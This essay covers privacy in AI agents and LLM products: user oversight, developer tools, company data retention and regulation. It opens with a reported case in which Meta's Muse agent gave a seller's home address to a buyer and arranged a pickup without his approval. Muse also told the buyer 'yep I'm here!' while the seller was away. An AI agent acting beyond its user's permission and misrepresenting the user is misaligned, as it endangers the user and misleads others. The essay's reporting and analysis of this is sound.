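This went wrong outside the laboratory in September 2026, when Muse, Meta's personal agent, gave a seller's home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge, according to Sataua's *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026). The seller, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, was selling a keyboard. The buyer arrived with his wife and daughter and texted that he was outside, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which retells a report in the Guardian. Muse replied "yep I'm here!" although Robb was out, and the family left after waiting 20 minutes.

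Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, but he said he never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. He had also given Muse standing permission to answer Marketplace messages but expected it to ask again before anyone visited, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Meta's David Singleton responded that the company had looked into similar complaints and repeatedly found that Muse was following users' direct instructions, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址* (2026).

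Under contextual integrity, the first four parameters look normal, because sellers routinely give buyers their addresses. Robb objected to the fifth, since he thought the address should have been sent only after he had agreed to a visit. A model that has learned the general norms of selling online could miss this condition, and a permission screen that covers only whether Muse may answer messages would not reveal it. Robb used the control he was offered, but it did not cover when his address could be shared.

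### Whether people catch a leak

An obvious remedy is to make the agent show each message to its user before sending it. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) tested this remedy with 300 Americans and six scenarios from PrivacyLens. In one scenario, a therapist posts on Facebook about the progress of a treatment. Participants first wrote their own message and then compared it with an agent's version. The researchers chose scenarios in which the agent's version always leaked something, and they did not mention privacy until after the comparison.

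Nearly half of the participants (48%) preferred the agent's message or thought both were good. Afterwards they rated how harmful each leak was, so the team could judge them by their own standards. Harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% in their own drafts to 38.4% after they had chosen, or to 55.0% counting those who liked both versions. Only 28.3% picked their own, less revealing draft and gave privacy as a reason. Most of the others judged the messages on things like tone and catchy wording.

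People might check more carefully if the data were their own or if someone had told them to look for leaks. But users who approve one routine email after another aren't looking for leaks either. These participants wrote fairly discreet messages themselves and then approved indiscreet ones, which suggests they were inattentive more than unconcerned about privacy.

A second experiment suggests a better use of that attention. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 people use an agent that spoke for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. Participants supplied real information about themselves, including things they would not want the others to know. One version of the agent asked users to approve every message, one never asked, and one asked only when a separate model detected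 something sensitive.

People with the third version felt more in control than those who approved everything, and they were better at spotting leaks. They also reported less concern about privacy and more trust. Perhaps people treat a rare interruption as a real decision but respond to constant ones out of habit. Muse could have worked this way by answering routine questions about the keyboard and stopping before it sent the address.

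Some people would rather let software do more of the work. For *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026), researchers interviewed 12 people about managing personal information across many apps, then asked 116 others to rate ideas for agents that could help. The top-ranked ideas were agents that clean up after the user has shared something, which appeal because users don't have to stop and think while writing a post. But respondents rated descriptions rather than working tools. Cleaning up also has limits, since an agent could delete Robb's Marketplace messages but the buyer would still know where he lives.

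The evidence so far suggests that people cannot supervise everything software does with their information, but that doesn't mean developers can leave users out. Participants in the oversight study disagreed about which leaks were harmful. In the 2023 interviews, one person happily gave ChatGPT her weight while another made hers up, and no default setting can suit both. A more promising arrangement is for people to set the limits and for software to ask before crossing one.

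A reliable detector of privacy leaks is therefore crucial if users are to avoid approving every message. PrivacyLens is somewhat encouraging, since the same models that leaked secrets were very good at recognizing the problem when asked about it separately. But the correct answer to every question was "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. The test could not measure false alarms, and too many of those would leave users approving every message again.

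## What falls to developers, companies and regulators

Programmers decide what software collects and where it sends the data before users see any privacy setting. Most programmers make these decisions without expert help. According to the slides for Li, Agarwal and Hong's *Coconut*, only 9% of the 234 developers they surveyed from Google Play, the Android app store, had ever worked with a privacy team. Li spent years on this problem before she turned to LLMs.

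### Tools for app developers

For *Coconut*, Li, Agarwal and Hong (2018) first interviewed nine Android developers. Some had lost track of what their own apps did with personal data, because the code changed often and nobody kept notes. The researchers then built Coconut, an add-on to the program most people use to write Android apps. When developers write a line that reads personal data, Coconut prompts them for a short note on how and why the app uses it. It also warns of possible problems, and may suggest recording a user's location to within 100 meters instead of 10.

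Eighteen developers then built a weather app with advertising, nine of them using Coconut. Six of the nine Coconut users chose the coarser location for the forecast, compared with two of the other nine. When asked afterwards where the app sent location data, eight Coconut users and only one of the others answered correctly. Most of those without Coconut had forgotten the weather service, the advertising library (ready-made code from Google), or both. The researchers had told both groups to take privacy into account, so a reminder to only one group does not explain the gap. Some Coconut users still ignored its warnings.

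In December 2020 Apple began requiring a privacy label for each app, a short standard summary of the data it collects. Developers wrote the labels themselves, and Apple published them without checking. Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, watched 12 developers fill in the forms for their own apps. Many thought the labels were a good idea and were willing to disclose their data practices, but still made mistakes. Apple gave familiar terms unusually narrow definitions, and the developers relied on the everyday meanings. They also didn't know everything that other companies' libraries collected.

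Li, Cranor and colleagues (2024) built *Matcha*, a tool to fix such mistakes in Google's version of the label. Suppose Carol's app sends its users' searches to a server.

1. Matcha scans her code for functions that read personal data or send it off the phone, and for telling keywords.
2. It takes her to the line that reads the search box. She adds a note, choosing "in-app search history" from a list.
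3. At the line that sends the searches, she adds a second note that links back to the first and explains why the data leaves the phone and what happens to it afterwards.
4. Matcha recognizes the outside libraries in her app and fills in what each one always collects. For optional collection it asks her. One login library can collect users' names, but her app doesn't use that feature, so she deletes the entry.
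5. Matcha turns her answers into a finished label, which she uploads to Google.

Carol supplies information about what happens on her server, which the software cannot detect, and the software provides information about what the libraries do, which she may not know.

Twelve developers made a privacy label for their own app with Google's form and then another with Matcha. Eleven corrected errors the second time. Together, the developers reported 92 types of data with Matcha, up from 52 with Google's form, and 84 of the 108 changes to those entries concerned outside libraries. One participant had forgotten a library because a colleague had handled that part of the app. Everyone used Matcha second, so practice may explain some of the improvement, and the researchers had no independent record of what each app did. One developer also made a new mistake with Matcha, classifying gender as sexual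 orientation after classifying it correctly on Google's form.

The errors in both label studies came mostly from ignorance and forgetfulness, which good tools can reduce. But developers who mislead users on purpose are unlikely to volunteer for a study, and a tool that relies on honest answers will not stop them.

LLMs make the problem of outside code more serious, because an app often sends its users' text to the company that hosts the model. The app's developer may also have a reason to share more than necessary. Mireshghallah and Li report that OpenAI offered developers free daily usage in return for sharing their traffic. Users usually had no way to find out that their text was being shared under this offer.

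### When an assistant writes the code

In their 2024 proposal, Li and colleagues warn that coding assistants could spread the same privacy flaw across many programs. Researchers had found security holes in code written by GitHub Copilot, so its code might have privacy flaws too. Developers often overlook privacy problems in their own code and would probably miss an assistant's as well.

This is a reasonable guess, but the proposal contains no direct evidence for it. An app can be secure and still violate privacy, for example by sending someone's exact location to an advertiser over an encrypted connection. The two security studies also date from 2022 and 2023, and assistants have improved a lot since then.

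A better assistant could do Coconut's job by asking why a weather app needs an exact location. But Coconut seems to have worked partly by making developers think about their own code, and they will think about it less if an agent writes both the code and the notes. In an October 2026 survey described in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026), 24% of respondents already let AI agents put changes into live products without human review. Repeating the weather-app experiment with current coding agents would be an easy way to test Li's concern.

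### Teams that build AI products

Hao-Ping Lee, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, studies the designers and engineers who build AI products. Lee's *Privacy in the age of AI* draws on interviews with 35 of them and identifies three barriers to privacy work: a team may not recognize a risk (awareness), may have little reason to act on it (motivation), or may not know what to do (ability). With Das and others, Lee has developed Privy, a tool that helps teams identify privacy risks while a product is still an idea. Such tools can help with awareness and ability, but motivation is more likely to depend on employers' incentives and legal penalties.

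Teams could also try out a design on simulated users, which would be much cheaper than recruiting real ones. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Yuxuan Li, Leyang Li, Lee, Das and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by having 12 models play participants in 15 well-known studies of security and privacy. In one of the original studies, people revealed more sensitive information when they could choose which of their answers to publish. A product team would want to discover before launch that a control that looked protective had the opposite effect.

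The models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger ones were not reliably better. In the tests of behavior, a simulation in which the design change makes no difference scores 50. Some setups scored above 95, but a score that high requires the behavior to be at least 63 times as common under one design as under the other. A simulation can therefore score highly by showing a strong effect in the right direction, even if real people showed a much weaker one. For now, simulated users might suggest problems to look for, but they are a poor substitute for asking people.

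### What companies keep, and why

In September 2025, Mireshghallah and Li made a table comparing the terms that major AI companies offered consumers. These terms change often, and Anthropic was reversing its own default that month, so the table is not a guide to current settings.

| Company | Trained on consumer chats | Usual retention | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unless the user opted out | Up to 30 days after deletion | Rated chats could be used for training despite an opt-out |
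| Anthropic | Unless the user opted out | 5 years, or 30 days after an opt-out | Up to 10 years for rated chats, 2 years for flagged ones |
| Google | Unless the user changed the default | 18 months | Up to 3 years for chats seen by human reviewers |

xAI, which makes Grok, also included users of the social network X by default, and could not remove their data from models it had already trained. Business customers got better terms. They could, for example, sign agreements under which OpenAI or Anthropic kept none of their data. Companies can evidently run these services without storing every conversation.

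Surprisingly, a user who had opted out of training could still hand over an entire conversation by clicking the "thumbs down" feedback button on a bad answer. The innocent explanation is that a rating is of little use without the text it refers to. But the company could ask for permission when the user clicks, while they still remember what the conversation contains.

Deletion had limits as well. ChatGPT's Temporary Chat kept conversations for up to 30 days. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats, including deleted ones, in a lawsuit brought by the *New York Times*. Millions of people unconnected to the case lost the ability to delete their data, whatever privacy settings they had chosen.

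Companies say they keep data for purposes that include improving their products, training new models, doing research, meeting legal duties, and detecting fraud and abuse. Mireshghallah and Li are unconvinced and call the opt-out systems "deliberately complex". Their evidence is largely the companies' policies and opt-out screens, which are good evidence of what companies allowed themselves to do, but not of how many chats they used or what the designers intended. At least one inconvenience was unnecessary, though. ChatGPT users had to give up their chat history to refuse training until OpenAI separated the two settings in 2024.

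### Privacy against other public aims

Abuse detection is the hardest of these reasons to dismiss, and Li and colleagues accept in their 2024 proposal that some monitoring may be necessary. Techniques that let a model work on encrypted text would hide conversations from hackers and courts, but also from the people trying to detect abuse.

Both sides of this conflict involve privacy interests. If a man asks a chatbot to find out where his former partner now lives, the company can protect her only by examining what he types. Mireshghallah and Li acknowledge that less visibility into how people use AI could make the other kinds of privacy incident more likely. Monitoring also has limits, because he could run an open model on his own computer, where no company would see the request.

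The need to detect abuse might justify keeping all chats for 30 days and suspicious ones for longer, but it does not justify keeping an ordinary conversation for five years just because its author did not find the opt-out. Companies could reasonably be asked to state a separate retention period for each purpose.

The second conflict is between publishers' disclosure rules and writers' fear of being caught using AI. Li and colleagues worry that this fear will discourage honest disclosure. The later position paper cites research by Li's group on people who deliberately conceal their AI use, and other studies suggesting that admitting to it at work can invite stigma. A disclosure rule then penalizes honest people most, because those who stay silent are hard to catch. Publishers could reduce the penalty by asking what the AI did, so that an author who used it to correct grammar does not look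 like one who had it write the argument.

### What regulators could do

Mireshghallah and Li doubt that users can protect themselves against companies that know far more than they do and design the choices users are given. According to Help Net Security, they think protection should not rest on individual choices alone, and that companies and policymakers should make privacy expectations enforceable. Mireshghallah told the outlet that companies should have to justify collecting and keeping data on a "strict need-to-know basis", with financial rewards for protecting privacy and penalties for violations. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to justify keeping a rated conversation for ten years.

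The position paper's legal proposal is narrower. American law already bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and Mireshghallah and Li want regulators to apply that ban to deceptive design in LLM products. They would also update the definition of a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates people into a choice, because agents increasingly act for their users and have weaknesses of their own. For example, a website might word a consent box so that an agent accepts it when the user would have refused.

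Mireshghallah and Li concede that encrypted computation and similar techniques can be prohibitively slow or awkward. This is a serious objection to requiring those techniques, but a weak one to shorter data retention or a clearer feedback button, which need no new technology.

Companies could also reply that strict limits would make their products worse. Chatbots need stored data to remember earlier conversations, and developers use real chats to find where a model fails. The strength of this objection depends on how much worse a model gets when its developer trains only on volunteered chats, which the position paper does not estimate. Anthropic was already a leading developer under its earlier policy, when the only chats it trained on were those users had chosen to submit, which suggests that the loss is bearable.

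The reach of enforcement depends on where people live and who violates their privacy. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. X had to delete data it had processed unlawfully, but only data from Europeans. Rules for companies do even less to stop a stalker who uses an open model. The position paper calls for regulatory help against such people but doesn't specify what kind.

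### From principles to tests

Official bodies have begun to work on the details. In May 2026, a committee of the Council of Europe, the human rights organization behind the data protection treaty Convention 108, circulated *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) for LLMs. The draft distinguishes a model from the system built around it and covers risks throughout a product's life. This fits Li's argument that studying the model alone is incomplete. The following month, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) published a joint test of whether agents leak data during 12 ordinary tasks, such as customer support, when nobody is trying to trick them. Among other things, they examined whether agents recognized sensitive data, considered who would receive it, and used only what they needed.

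Industry is drafting standards too. MLCommons, a consortium known for its tests of computing speed, released a first draft of its Agent Privacy Risk Taxonomy on 1 October 2026. According to *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026), the draft sorts 25 ways agents can mishandle personal information into five domains and adds a six-stage method for tracing an incident from its trigger to the resulting harm. The working group wants agents to use only the data they need for what the user intended, and it aims to turn the list into benchmarks in 2027.

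The draft is open for comment and is not binding. It focuses on what agents do rather than what models have memorized, which is close to the shift Mireshghallah and Li called for a year earlier. Benchmarks could also provide some of the missing motivation if customers compared scores before buying or regulators asked for them.

A good score before release would not be enough, however. In the survey Kota describes, 42% of respondents who test AI before release said that failures had slipped through, and about half of those failures reached customers. These figures cover all kinds of failures, so they don't measure privacy violations. Kota's examples show how a privacy violation could happen even when all of a company's documents are in order. The company can offer an opt-out and record each user's choice correctly, but a later training job may never check it.
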